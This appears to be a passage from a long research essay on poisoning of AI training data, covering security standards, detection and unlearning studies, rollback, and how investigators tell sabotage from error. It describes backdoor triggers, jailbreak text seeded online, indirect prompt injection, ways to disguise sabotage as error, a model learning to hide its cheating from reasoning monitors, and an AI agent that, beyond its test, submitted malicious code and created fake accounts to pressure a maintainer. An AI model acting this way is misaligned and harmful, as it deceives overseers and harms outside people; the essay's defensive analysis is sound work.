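Banerjee and Aarne wrote that integrity has no equivalent of RAND's report, meaning no framework that "maps the threat landscape, defines security levels, or provides concrete defensive guidance." Some of these three claims hold up better than others.

The claim about threats is too strong. RAND's own report cites two public catalogues of attacks on AI systems, one from MITRE and one from NIST, and both cover poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne do go beyond listing techniques by also considering who would attack and why.

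The claim about guidance is also too strong now. The SL5 standard explains how to isolate and screen outside data, and RAND's baseline guide recommends measures against poisoning. In July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, published an updated list of 247 control objectives for AI. The list's model security section has 13 controls and covers model poisoning.

NIST is also writing overlays for AI, in a project now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. According to Digital Health Insights, they will cover integrity as well as confidentiality and availability. They may start from a much lower level of security than the SL5 standard, which will build on requirements stricter than the catalogue's "high" set of controls. In a draft outline for one overlay, NIST (2026) assumed that users already had the "moderate" set.

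None of these texts specifies what a company needs to withstand poisoning by a criminal group, as opposed to an intelligence agency. The SL5 standard covers only the top security level, and most of its controls deal with theft or with security in general.

Banerjee and Aarne describe the Task Force's work as a standard for protecting weights. They want NIST to add integrity to such standards instead of creating a separate one, starting with SL3 and moving up as the technology matures. The Task Force started with SL5 because buildings and chips take the longest. The two approaches are compatible, but a company that wants to protect its data against insiders this year would get more from an SL3 integrity standard.

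A company may also need different levels for different assets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to the secrecy of research ideas, and suggests that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. Training data could have its own level too. The paper is also somewhat relevant to poisoning, because the design of a data filter is the kind of knowledge the paper proposes keeping secret.

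### Which level the leading laboratories meet

No leading laboratory has published an independent audit of its security level. The best estimate, from *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies broadly at SL3, with some stronger measures at Anthropic. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described allowing only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits how much data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit with network controls, and SL4 requires hardware enforcement. The essay finds some evidence of similar steps at OpenAI, though less detail is public.

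Other sources are less precise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls below SL5 and that companies will probably not reach that level before AI can automate AI research.

A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops, though this was becoming less common. RAND's SL2 benchmark already calls for storing weights only on servers. If the speaker was right, at least one laboratory did not meet this SL2 requirement at the time.

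All these estimates use levels designed around theft or secrecy. A laboratory could meet SL3 for its weights and still keep no reliable record of its training data, so the SL3 estimate does not contradict Forethought's lower guess about how well leading companies protected integrity.

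## Detect, Unlearn, Restore: repairing a model after poisoning

A laboratory that meets a demanding security standard can still find that its model has learned from poisoned data. Deleting the poison and retraining from scratch would remove the effect, but this can take months for a large model. Machine unlearning is a faster repair that changes the trained model's weights to remove what it learned from particular samples while keeping the rest. Researchers developed it mainly to comply with privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data.

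In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, June 2026), two researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington apply unlearning to models that summarise documents. They assume that an attacker has slipped bad examples into the dataset a developer uses for fine-tuning. There is no trigger, so the finished model misbehaves on ordinary documents. Each of their four attacks leaves the documents alone and changes the summaries:

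- Sentiment inversion presents good news as bad, or the reverse.
- Toxic injection adds abusive language.
- Factual distortion changes one name, date or number.
- Representational bias changes how a group of people appears, for example by giving leadership roles mostly to men.

One model was trained on data in which 10% of the examples had their sentiment inverted. It turned a report of an earthquake that had killed at least 47 people into good news, saying that thousands of residents were enjoying a camping trip.

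The experiments covered nine models, including T5-Small, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, and six collections of news, encyclopedia and scientific texts. The training sets had up to 30,000 examples, and usually 5–20% of them were poisoned. These shares are far higher than in the pre-training experiments, but 10% of a 5,000-example set is only 500 examples, which a single dishonest supplier could provide.

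### Finding the suspect samples

The search starts from a trained model and asks how much each training example affected it. An influence function estimates how the model's error on a test example v would change if a training example z had counted slightly more:

I(z, v) = −∇L(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the error, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights, and H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the error curves around the current weights. For a model with 400 million weights, H would have about 160 quadrillion entries, so Thota and Nilizadeh use an approximation called DataInf. They expect poison to have a large influence because the model learns from it a false connection that nothing in the clean data supports, such as pairing sad stories with happy summaries.

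"Detect, Unlearn, Restore" averages each example's influence over 1,000 clean documents and selects the 20% of examples with the largest averages, positive or negative. When 10% of the data was poisoned, the selected examples included between 71% and 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the attack. A random selection of the same size would have included 20% on average.

Four automatic checks are then run on the content of these examples. A sentiment classifier flags a summary that is positive when the document is negative, or the reverse. Another program looks for toxic language, a third measures whether the document supports the summary, and a fourth compares how often harmful descriptions appear next to mentions of different groups. An example that fails any check is treated as poison. Between 86% and 96% of the flagged examples were actually poison.

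The paper also reports that this procedure found 84–94% of the poison, which probably means the poison within the most influential fifth, the only part the checks examine. It cannot mean all the poison, because for every model and attack the reported figure is higher than the share of all the poison that falls in that fifth. If so, multiplying the two shares gives about 80% of all the poison found in the best case (0.86 × 0.93) and 60% in the worst (0.71 × 0.84).

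An attacker who knows the method can lower these numbers. When the researchers spread the poison evenly across examples with high, medium and low influence, the reported detection rate fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The content checks also cover only the four attacks tested, and Thota and Nilizadeh acknowledge that new attacks may need new checks. Backdoors could also be a problem, because the method measures influence on ordinary documents and a backdoor has little effect until its trigger appears.

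### The unlearning step

The unlearning step reverses the usual training update, so that the error grows, but only on the detected poison:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α Σ ∇L(D, s; θ(t))

The sum runs over a batch of detected pairs, each with a document D and a summary s. The weights are θ, and the step size is α. The ByteDance intern's former colleagues accuse him of applying the same reversal to good data.

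Thota and Nilizadeh used a step size of 0.00001, batches of 16 pairs and at most 50 steps. Without such limits, gradient ascent can eventually ruin the model, because the error on a sample can grow indefinitely. The limits also matter because some of the flagged pairs are clean, and unlearning those pushes the model away from correct behaviour.

Every ten steps, the researchers tested the model on 500 clean documents using ROUGE-1, a score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. If the score fell below 95% of its original value, they went back to the previous checkpoint. This rule protects the quality of the summaries but does not show whether the poison is gone, since the attacks were designed to leave ROUGE scores almost unchanged. To test for remaining poison, the researchers separately ran the sentiment, toxicity, fact and bias checks on new summaries.

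### What the repair recovered and what it cost

Recovery is the share of poisoned samples whose bad behaviour no longer appears after the repair. Thota and Nilizadeh compared their method with five others at 10% poison, averaged over all the models and datasets:

| Method | What it does | Recovery | Time listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Deletes the poison and repeats the fine-tuning | 100% | 18 minutes |
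| Gradient ascent | Increases the error on detected poison | 85.3% | 14 minutes |
| Sharded training (SISA) | Trains ten models on separate parts of the data and retrains the affected ones | 76.1% | 22 minutes |
| Pruning | Removes the 5% of neurons most active on the poison | 70.0% | 8 minutes |
| TracIn with unlearning | Finds the poison with a different influence method | 68.0% | 35 minutes |
| Adversarial training | Limits how much any sample can affect the model | 59.0% | 25 minutes |

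The unlearning did little damage, lowering the average ROUGE-1 score by 0.004. The poison had also made the models copy more sentences from the documents instead of rephrasing them, and the unlearning reversed this side effect.

The repair saves little time, however. The 14 minutes for gradient ascent do not include another 14 minutes for calculating the influence scores, so a complete repair took 28 minutes, compared with 18 for retraining. Retraining also requires someone to find the poison first. If that takes the same 14 minutes, retraining takes 32 minutes in total, so the repair saves the developer four minutes but leaves about 15% of the damage in place. The paper's introduction claims that the method is four to six times faster, which these figures do not support for a single repair.

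For the larger models, computing the influence scores took about three hours and each round of unlearning took about eight minutes, compared with several hours for each retraining. The method therefore makes more sense when a developer expects to unlearn repeatedly with the same scores. The exact recovery rates are uncertain because, for the tests against attackers who knew the defence, the paper's introduction gives 78–82% while its results section gives 89–91%.

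A company that downloads a finished summarisation model has no training data to search for poisoned samples. Thota and Nilizadeh instead test the model by making small changes to a document's opening sentences, such as swapping letters or synonyms, and measuring how much more often the model leaves those sentences out of its summary. Clean models averaged 3.0 on this sensitivity score, and poisoned models averaged between 8.2 and 10.9. A threshold of 7.5 separated them without false alarms. A company can use the test to decide whether to reject a model, but not to find poisoned samples to unlearn.

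Thota and Nilizadeh discuss access to the weights, future attacks and errors in the classifiers, but not access controls, signed data or logs, or how to tell an attacker's example from an honest mistake. The repair works regardless of intent, because gradient ascent treats both kinds of example the same way. However, the influence scores are useful only if the stored dataset is the one the model learned from, so the repair depends on the infrastructure. If an attacker swapped in a poisoned file for training and then restored the original, for example, the search would examine clean examples and find nothing.

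### When some of the poison stays hidden

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a name to the problem of repairing a model when the developer has found only some of the poison. The share found is α = |F| / |M|, where M is the set of manipulated samples and F is the subset the developer has identified. In a privacy case, α is 1 because the person requesting deletion specifies the data.

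"Detect, Unlearn, Restore" assumes that the known poisoned samples are a random selection from all the poison. A developer would get such a selection by carefully inspecting a random part of the dataset. Inspecting 10% of the data would reveal about 10% of the poison, and multiplying that amount by ten would give an estimate of the total. Finding 80% of the poison this way would require inspecting about 80% of the data.

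Goel and colleagues tested what happens when a developer finds only some of the poison. They put a small white patch on 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and gave them all the same wrong label. The trained model then assigned that label to any image with the patch. If the developer had found less than 80% of the poisoned images, deleting those and retraining from scratch did not help, because the 100 or more that remained were enough to recreate the backdoor.

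If language models behave similarly, the 250-document experiment gives a rough idea of the share of poisoned documents a developer would have to find. In that experiment, 100 documents were too few to create a backdoor. To leave no more than 100, a developer would have to find 60% of 250 planted documents, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000. Planting more documents therefore gives an attacker some protection against a clean-up.

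A partial clean-up can still help against other kinds of poison. In a second test, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs, and the results of retraining improved steadily as they identified more of the wrong labels. But even with this kind of poison, a developer who deleted only 60–80% of it would not expect perfect results. Retraining achieved 100% recovery in the summarisation tests, which suggests that Thota and Nilizadeh deleted all the poison they had planted, including what their search would have missed.

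One unlearning method, selective synaptic dampening, removed the white-patch backdoor even when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. It compares how important each weight is for the known poison and for the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights that matter far more for the poison. However, it lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by an average of about nine percentage points, and it did not fix the model's confusion of cats and dogs caused by wrong labels. The researchers found that the backdoor depended disproportionately on a few weights, while the effect of the wrong labels was spread more widely.

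In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) made this method less damaging by changing how it calculates each weight's importance, so that fewer values are extreme. They tested it with different amounts of the poison identified, from a single image to all of it. On average, their version reduced accuracy by 1.41% and restored the correct label for 93.72% of poisoned test images, compared with 40.68% for full retraining. These experiments used image classifiers, so it is unclear whether a backdoor in a large language model would be confined to so few weights.

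A developer can also prepare for unlearning by saving the gradient for the whole dataset at the end of the original training. The method in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts from this the gradient for the data the developer wants to keep, which leaves the gradient for the data to be forgotten. It then takes one step of gradient ascent, resets the weights most closely tied to the unwanted data, and trains on the data to be kept. Newatia and colleagues report that this works even when the developer has identified only 10% of the corrupted data. The saved gradient needs the same protection as a checkpoint, because someone who altered it could misdirect the repair.

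### When the developer knows all of it

Knowing exactly which samples are poisoned does not guarantee a successful repair. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. The methods were given every poisoned sample and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training, but none could remove every kind of poison tested.

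Gradient ascent reduced the effects of two kinds of poison in the image classifier but brought no similar improvement in GPT-2. Against a third kind, meant to make the image classifier worse overall, it reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Continuing to train on clean data worked much better against this third kind. With 750 poisoned images, it raised accuracy from 81.67% to 87.71%, close to the 89.24% of a model retrained without the poison.

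Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned samples seem to move the weights further than the same number of clean samples do, so a short repair may not bring them back. They may also move the weights in a direction that training on clean data hardly affects. The support for both ideas comes from simple models whose best weights can be calculated directly, so this is weaker evidence about large language models.

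These results do not directly contradict those of Thota and Nilizadeh, because they used newer and mostly larger models and their poison had no trigger. The GPT-2 attack made the model give a chosen answer whenever a prompt contained a particular word. Gradient ascent may therefore work against a general change in behaviour but fail against a backdoor. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods on image models, also found that results depend heavily on the type of attack. One method kept its accuracy after unlearning 2,500 wrongly labelled images but not after 5,000.

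Confirming that a repair has worked is also difficult. A common test checks whether the model still predicts the deleted samples unusually well, as it would if it had memorized them. Most of the eight methods did well on this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used random noise as the poison and found traces of it by checking whether the model's gradients still matched the noise. A developer who relied on the common test could have released a model that was still poisoned.

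### Tracing bad behaviour to training samples

Investigators often start with a strange answer from the model and don't know which data caused it. Influence functions are meant to trace a prediction to the training samples behind it, but Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Δ-Influence* that the standard versions often failed to identify the poisoned samples in image models.

The paper's detection method needs only one image that the poisoned model gets wrong. It calculates each training image's influence on that mistake, then recalculates it after each of a series of changes to the misclassified image. Each change combines a random new label with an ordinary edit such as blurring or rotation. This breaks the connection between the misclassified image and the poison, so the influence of poisoned samples drops under almost every change, while the influence of clean samples shows no consistent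 trend. The method flags a training image only if its influence falls sharply under nearly all the changes.

Li and colleagues then tried several ways to remove the flagged images. Selective synaptic dampening made the model much less accurate when many of the flagged images were clean, while retraining still worked well. A developer with an unreliable detector may therefore do better to delete too much data and retrain than to use a more targeted method.

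Changing a label has no direct equivalent when a model writes open-ended text, so language models would need a different version of this method. Scale is another obstacle. Computing influence scores for the larger summarisation models took three hours. If that covered 30,000 examples, scoring ten billion web documents would take about a million hours on the same hardware. Developers would probably have to narrow the search first, for example to documents from one website or supplier.

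### Retraining on clean data

Full retraining is much more practical after fine-tuning than after pre-training, because the developer can start again from the original model. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned Llama 3.2 3B so that names such as "James Bond" made it misjudge a text's sentiment. The attack succeeded on 90.29% of test prompts. After full fine-tuning on a clean version of the dataset, the rate was 22.56%, close to the model's error rate of roughly 20% without a trigger.

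For this repair, Sivapiromrat and colleagues went back to the weights from before any fine-tuning instead of cleaning the poisoned ones, a step they say was crucial. They also had an exact copy of the dataset without the poison, which a real victim might not have.

Resetting and retraining only part of the model could save some work. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, contain about two-thirds of the weights. Retraining only these layers reduced the attack's success rate to 26.81%. Retraining the embedding layer as well, which turns tokens into numbers, lowered it to 22.97%. Retraining only the embedding layer left it at 86.61%.

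Investigators should also keep looking after they find one trigger. In the experiment, several triggers worked in the same model almost as well as each did alone, so deleting the examples for one name could leave the others in place.

These repair methods all assume that someone can produce a clean dataset. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) found that poison could survive all 11 data-level defences it tested. If a developer retrains on data that has only been filtered, the new model may learn the same bad behaviour as the old one.

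### Scanning a model for backdoors

In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that looks for a backdoor in the finished model, without knowing the trigger or what it does. It relies on three signs that the company's researchers found in poisoned models:

- **Attention:** The model concentrates on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes much more predictable.
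- **Memory:** When researchers prompt the model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation, it tends to repeat pieces of the poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger.
- **Inexact triggers:** Part of a trigger often works too. For example, the first few letters of the word "DEPLOYMENT" might be enough.

The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious strings, and scores them using the three signs. It then produces a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs no extra training and only runs the model forwards, which limits the computation required. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms.

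The scanner needs access to the weights, so a customer who uses a model through a provider's website cannot run it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that makes a model write many different kinds of insecure code, like the one in the fictional 2028 attack, is harder to find. Microsoft therefore recommends it as one defence among several. The scanner would also miss the steady bias in the summarisation experiments, because those attacks had no trigger.

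A successful scan could make repair easier. If the model repeats part of a poisoned document, investigators can search the stored training data for that text and find its source. They can also test the trigger again after the repair. More safety training alone may not be enough. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

### Rollback and replay

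Rollback returns the model to a checkpoint saved before it trained on the poisoned data, and replay repeats the later training without that data. The restored model never learned from the poisoned data, so there is no need to remove the poison's effects from the weights.

Suppose a training run takes twelve months and poison enters at the end of month nine. The developer restores the checkpoint from that date and repeats the last three months of training on the same machines, so the model is ready after fifteen months plus the time the investigation takes. Without the checkpoint, the developer would have to repeat all twelve months. Either way, the developer has to redo any post-training, because it started from the poisoned model.

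The developer may not know when the poison entered. If investigators know the trigger, they can test the saved checkpoints, starting in the middle and halving the range each time. With twelve monthly checkpoints, this takes at most four tests. The tests show when the backdoor started working, but the model may have trained on many poisoned documents before then, so the developer should go back further than the first checkpoint that fails.

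Rollback saves much less when the poison is scattered through the whole dataset. If 250 poisoned documents sit at random positions in a twelve-month run, the model trains on the first after about a day and a half on average. Returning to a checkpoint from before that point would discard nearly the whole run. A developer might accept a checkpoint trained on only 50 of the documents, well short of the number a backdoor seems to need. That checkpoint would come about 2.4 months into the run, leaving 9.6 months to repeat. The developer would need a record of the order of the training data to identify it.

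Rollback therefore works best against poison that arrived late in training, such as a bad batch from a contractor or a file that an intruder altered. It also works well for poisoned fine-tuning, where the original model is a natural checkpoint and only a few hours of work may be lost.

### Restoration compared with infrastructure controls

Infrastructure controls try to keep unauthorised changes out, and restoration repairs the damage after someone has noticed it. They require different knowledge and fail in different ways:

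| | Infrastructure controls | Unlearning | Rollback and replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they act | Before, during and after training | After someone has identified poisoned samples | After someone has worked out when the poison entered |
| What the developer must know | Who may change each system, and what the approved files are | The bad behaviour and often most of the poison | Which checkpoint is clean and which data to leave out |
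| Cost | Continuous spending and slower research, even without an attack | Minutes to hours for small fine-tuned models, and some loss of quality | All the training since the chosen checkpoint |
| How they fail | An authorised person adds poison, or the approved data already contains it | Hidden poison keeps working, or the repair damages the model | The checkpoint or the records are false, or the poison was there from the start |

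An access rule can stop an intruder from changing a dataset even if nobody could recognise the poison by reading it, whereas unlearning works only after someone has recognised the poison. But unlearning can also deal with poison that was already in the data when the company collected it. Until someone notices the poison, customers keep using the model, and repairing it later does not fix the insecure code it already wrote for them.

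Records of where data came from can also make up for weak detection. If all the known poison came from one supplier, deleting everything from that supplier might raise the share of poison removed from a few per cent to nearly all, though it would also delete some clean data. This works less well if the attacker used hundreds of unrelated websites. Draganov and colleagues similarly recommend combining such records with audits of the data and the finished model.

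Rollback depends even more directly on infrastructure controls. An intruder who can write to the checkpoint store can put a backdoor into the month-nine checkpoint, and the developer will then repeat three months of clean training on top of it. The intruder can do similar harm by changing the data log. If the log falsely shows the poison arriving in month eleven, the developer will restore the checkpoint from the end of month ten, which was already trained on a month of poisoned data. Signed logs and protected hashes of the checkpoints would expose both changes, but only if the developer started keeping them before the intruder got in.

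## Sabotage or error: establishing who poisoned a model and why

A developer can put a clean model back into service before anyone knows whether an attacker or a careless colleague corrupted the old one. Outsiders find the cause even harder to establish, as two well-known cases show. Banerjee and Aarne write that the jailbreak writer Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 by putting text in public GitHub repositories. Banerjee says that Pliny's posts on X also backdoored Grok 4, but inadvertently.

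### The evidence in the DeepSeek and Grok cases

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) is a first-hand account of the DeepSeek case and the only source Banerjee and Aarne cite for it. Pliny prompted R1 to research Pliny's writing on "liberating" AI models and then to liberate itself. R1 dropped its restrictions, even without a live internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that it must have learned from Pliny's GitHub repository, which held jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

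Figueroa and Pliny inferred this from R1's behaviour and do not report seeing DeepSeek's training data. R1 could have learned about Pliny from forum posts and news articles, or the prompt could have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. A simple test would be to replace Pliny's name with an invented one. If R1 still dropped its restrictions, the repository would not be needed to explain why. A more expensive test would be to train two small models, one with the repository and one without. Figueroa and Pliny do not report running either test.

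They also don't say that Pliny posted the text to poison DeepSeek. Pliny's clearest statement of intent concerns another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max, which Pliny got to produce obscene lyrics. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes Pliny saying the attack used "custom protocols I seeded into the internet months ago". But Qwen found this text with its search tool. A security researcher told The Stack that he would call this indirect prompt injection, in which a model obeys hostile instructions that it reads while answering, with no change to its training data.

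The evidence about Grok is weaker. Banerjee describes no tests of the "!Pliny" prompt and does not say whether Grok could search the web at the time. Web search caused another odd behaviour, according to an xAI explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (Willison (2025)). When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". Typing "!Pliny" could similarly have led Grok to Pliny's latest posts, in which case the training data might have played no part. Repeating the prompt with search turned off would show which explanation is right.

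Both stories are plausible, since public jailbreak text could easily end up in a training set. But neither shows that Pliny intended to change what a model learned.

### Four questions for an investigator

Suppose a company's coding model leaves out a password check whenever a file mentions a certain bank. To find out who is responsible, investigators have to answer four questions, and each needs its own evidence:

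| Question | Main evidence | What can mislead investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Which data caused the behaviour? | Tracing the behaviour to training samples, then retraining without them | Manipulated influence scores, or several sources that teach the same thing |
| Which account added the data? | Storage and pipeline logs | Accounts that many people or programs share |
| Who used the account? | Login records, the device and the location | Stolen passwords and keys |
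| What did that person intend? | Motive, preparation and concealment | Honest people who hide a mistake |

Sample tracing might produce 300 suspicious examples, but participants can manipulate the scores it relies on. To confirm that the examples caused the problem, the company can repeat the fine-tuning without them and see whether the model includes the password check again.

Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, demonstrated such manipulation in federated learning, where several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant sends its changes to the weights to a central server, which gives it a score estimating its contribution. In the study, one participant added a small batch of synthetic examples with labels that were rare or missing in its own data. It adjusted the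 batch so that the participant's changes pointed in the same direction as the model's recent progress and had a normal size. Its score rose and most honest participants' scores fell, while the model stayed equally accurate.

Gao and colleagues warn that this could lead people to misidentify harmful participants. They tested a participant that wanted credit, not one that wanted to frame someone else, but a company still shouldn't accuse a supplier based on an influence score alone.

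The logs may then show that a service account called "data-import" wrote the 300 examples. A service account belongs to a program, and dozens of engineers may be able to start that program. The logs therefore have to record who started each job as well as which account wrote the file. Even then, the person who added the data may not have poisoned it. When an engineer imports a contractor's weekly batch, every example in it goes in under the company's name rather than the contractor's.

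If the log leads to one engineer's account, login records can show whether the session came from her usual laptop and whether she used a physical security key. A worm like Miasma could have stolen her credentials, so a valid password is weak evidence that she was the one who logged in. A security key is better evidence, but malware on the laptop could still take over the session after she logged in.

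Intent is the hardest thing to establish from technical records. Investigators can ask whether the engineer had a grievance, whether she had read the filter code beforehand when her work didn't require it, and whether she hid what she did. Many people would delete an embarrassing script after a colleague noticed the fault, but hiding a change before anyone has noticed a problem is harder to explain innocently. The falsified logs that the ByteDance intern's former colleagues allege would be this second kind of concealment.

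### Mistakes that look like attacks

Wrong labels are common in ordinary datasets, so an investigator who finds thousands of them has not necessarily found an attack. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a study from Germany's federal information security agency, cites error rates as high as 30%.

Errors that form a pattern are more suspicious than scattered ones, but chance can also produce patterns. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, the probability that all ten examples containing a certain phrase have wrong labels is 0.3^10, or about one in 170,000. But if the dataset has a million phrases that each appear ten times, about six of them will have only wrong labels by chance. An investigator who searches the whole dataset for patterns will therefore probably find a phrase that looks like a trigger.

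Honest errors also tend to cluster. One labeller may misunderstand an instruction, or a faulty script may damage every file from the same source. According to Berghoff and colleagues, tracing such problems requires good documentation of how the developer collected and processed the data. An investigator with these records could see, for example, that ten bad labels all came from the same labeller on the same afternoon.

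A model can also get worse without any individual bad example. In model collapse, developers repeatedly train new models on text that earlier models wrote. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data at each round as a mix:

D(t) = (1 − λ) D(0) + λ M(t)

D(0) is the human data, M(t) is the current model's output, and λ is the share of synthetic text. Models favour common patterns, so each round contains fewer rare ones than the last. The output becomes less varied, and performance on unusual subjects falls early. To a user, this could look like sabotage. Xie and Hu distinguish this decline from poisoning mainly by the absence of an attacker, which doesn't help an investigator who doesn't yet know whether there was one. A saboteur could also cause the decline by secretly raising λ.

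Mistakes in training settings can also be hard to tell from sabotage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied that penalty to its written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by taking a shortcut without mentioning it.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

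Someone who wanted to make a model harder to monitor could have made the same change. Google found good evidence of the cause in a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This comparison shows that the setting changed the behaviour, but the results would have been the same if an employee had applied the penalty deliberately. An investigator would need the code history to find out who made the change, and other evidence to find out why.

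A model's behaviour can even implicate someone who did nothing. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that in July 2025 Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, which is what a model with a secret loyalty to Musk might do. According to xAI, in an explanation Willison quotes, Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI had an obvious interest in giving an innocent explanation, but this one does account for the behaviour without any tampering.

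### How much each clue should count

Bayes' rule shows how to combine several clues. It starts with the odds of sabotage before anyone looks at the evidence. Each clue then multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the clue appears in cases of sabotage than in cases of error:

odds after = odds before × P(clue | sabotage) / P(clue | error)

Suppose a company estimates from experience that one in 200 cases of corrupted training data is sabotage, so the odds of sabotage are 1 to 199. These numbers are invented because nobody has published reliable rates.

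The investigators first find that someone wrote to the dataset without approval. They estimate that this happens in 60% of sabotage cases and 5% of errors, so it is 12 times more likely under sabotage. The odds of sabotage become 12 to 199, which is a probability of 12/211, or 5.7%. Most cases with an unapproved write are still errors, just as most intrusion alerts are false alarms.

They then find that the bad behaviour always follows the same trigger. If this pattern appears in 50% of sabotage cases and 1% of errors, finding it multiplies the odds of sabotage by 50. The odds are now 600 to 199, a probability of 75%.

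The result depends heavily on the starting odds. With the same two clues, the probability of sabotage would be 23% if one incident in 2,000 were sabotage, and 97% if one in 20 were. Two investigators could agree about all the evidence and still reach different conclusions because they disagree about how common sabotage is.

The calculation also assumes that the clues are independent within each group, meaning that an error with an unapproved write is no more likely than any other error to have a consistent trigger. This is doubtful, because an engineer in a hurry might skip the approval and run a script that pastes the same faulty template into thousands of examples, producing both clues. If 10% of errors with an unapproved write also had a consistent trigger, a consistent trigger would be only five times as likely under sabotage as under error, and the final probability of sabotage would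 be 23% instead of 75%.

The ratio of 50 may also be much too high for data from the public web. If Banerjee is right about Grok, "!Pliny" was a consistent trigger that nobody planned.

An attacker who imitates an error causes a more serious problem, because the evidence then makes sabotage look less likely. Such an attacker might set a filter's threshold to 0.09 instead of 0.90, ask a busy colleague to approve the change, and avoid using a trigger. Investigators would then find neither an unapproved write nor a consistent trigger. Unapproved writes are absent in 40% of sabotage cases and 95% of errors, and consistent triggers are absent in 50% of sabotage cases and 99% of errors. Multiplying the starting odds by these two ratios gives a probability of sabotage of about 0.1%, which is about a fifth of what it was before the investigation.

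To tell sabotage from error, investigators can look for evidence that the attacker could not arrange in advance, such as payments, private messages, or a series of "mistakes" by one person that all helped the same outsider. But a patient attacker can use a colleague's account, so even strong evidence of sabotage may point to the wrong person.

### When an AI agent may have made the change

The account in the log may belong to an AI agent instead of a person. The agent might have followed a person's orders, obeyed instructions hidden in a file it had read, misunderstood its task, or pursued a goal that nobody gave it. To tell these cases apart, the company needs a record of everything the agent read and did.

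An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what such an inquiry can find. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI (2026) says that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but that no real harm resulted. The target was ordinary software, but the same method could put malicious code into a tool that prepares training data.

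The first three questions were easy to answer. Security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI reports that the team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. The team knew which model had been running and could read what it had done.

Determining intent took until October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the exercise in simulated copies of the original environment. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, which would make the attack an honest mistake, but it gave invalid reasons for this belief. When asked directly about situations in which it had attacked, the model often answered that attacking would harm real people. AISI reports that telling the model, in some replays,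 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. If the mistaken belief had caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them.

Investigators can put a suspected AI agent back in the same situation hundreds of times and change one fact at a time, which they cannot do with a human suspect. To do this, they must have kept the exact model, its instructions and its tools. However, the agent may behave differently if it recognises the replay as a test.

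The agent's written reasoning is also weak evidence of its motives. Google's accidental penalty shows that training can make a model stop mentioning what it does. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, and said monitoring also matters for understanding an incident afterwards.

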